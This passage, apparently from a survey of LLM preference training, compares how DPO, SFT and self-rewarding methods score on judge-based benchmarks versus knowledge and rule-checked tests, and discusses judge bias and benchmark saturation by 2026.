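DPO raised the Arena-Hard score every time, by 4.6 to 22.8 points. World knowledge fell each time, by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Instruction following changed by no more than 2 points, within its margin of error of about 3.5. Safety improved noticeably only for the Magpie model. On this evidence, most of DPO's gains appeared only in the judge's scores. However, UltraFeedback's pairs came from other models, so pairing the model's own best and worst answers might have given better or worse results.

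The SFT rows show that imitation can have the same effect. The model trained on Magpie scored four times as high on Arena-Hard as the one trained on Tülu's data but did worse on all three kinds of test with known answers, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have chosen the wrong dataset.

A model's MT-Bench score can also rise sharply with little gain in knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to imitate about 3,000 conversations from ShareGPT, which raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on the full collection of conversations raised the MMLU score to 47.1, but the MT-Bench score only to 6.00. They concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a style that GPT-4, the test's judge, rates highly. Tests scored by a judge model can therefore overstate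 the gains from either method, depending on how closely the reference answers or the training judge's preferences match the test judge's preferences.

Yet knowledge tests can miss real improvements. Zheng and colleagues asked two models how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated a sentence about the money supply. Vicuna-13B, the same model after SFT on conversations, explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. Most people would prefer the second answer, but the two models score only five points apart on MMLU.

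People's votes differ from knowledge tests too. Among eight leading models in 2024, Feuer and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had correlations of 0.68 and 0.65 with two collections of tests with known answers, while Arena-Hard had correlations of 0.40 and 0.51 with the same collections. Arena-Hard's judge therefore seems to exaggerate the existing difference between what people like and what these tests measure, although eight models are too few for precise estimates.

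The self-rewarding model fits this pattern. Its AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores rose, but its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall. MMLU stayed at about 69%. Yuan and colleagues had expected little improvement on such tasks because their training prompts mostly asked for other things. In their own blind ratings, the researchers favoured the final model, which suggests that its answers became more appealing even though it gained no knowledge. But the ratings covered 50 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

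Other experiments found an advantage in contrasting good and bad answers without using a judge model to score the test, including those with SPIN, Geng and colleagues' pairs from weak models, and Pang and colleagues' mathematics problems. So the case for learning from bad answers doesn't depend entirely on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Their scores are least reliable for measuring the size of the advantage.

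IFEval, a popular test of instruction following, uses a program instead of a judge. The program checks 25 kinds of rule, such as a word limit, so a pleasant style doesn't raise the score. But a model can satisfy all the rules and still write a useless answer, and passing one version of a request doesn't guarantee passing another. Dong and colleagues found that changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many requests it had passed. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval, but its score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%, when it had to pass all ten versions of each request. The ranking of models also changed, with Gemma-3-27B rising from 17th to 7th.

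### How much room is left in 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval to compare ways of training small open models. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) compared nine preference methods on it, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct ranged from 36.7% to 49.5%, a wide enough range to separate the best method from the worst. But four of the nine methods scored between 45.1% and 46.7%, too close to rank with only 805 instructions.

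The leading models of 2026 have far less room to improve on these tests. GPT-4 already scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, scored 84.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 94.9% on Arena-Hard in tests by Shi and colleagues. Models have improved a lot since then, so most of the best ones would probably have similar scores near the maximum on all three tests. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2024 that MT-Bench was already a poor way to compare preference methods.

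Many papers on preference training now report Arena-Hard alongside AlpacaEval, and some add Arena-Hard's style-controlled score. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, most of the advantage of training on a model's own pairs disappeared under that score. Other papers replace GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o as the baseline, which makes high win rates harder to reach.

A stronger baseline doesn't help if the judge can't recognise a correct answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. It made some of these mistakes on problems it could solve when asked directly, because the answers it was judging misled it. Asking it to solve each question itself first reduced the failures to 6, and including its solution in the judging prompt as a reference reduced them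 to 3.
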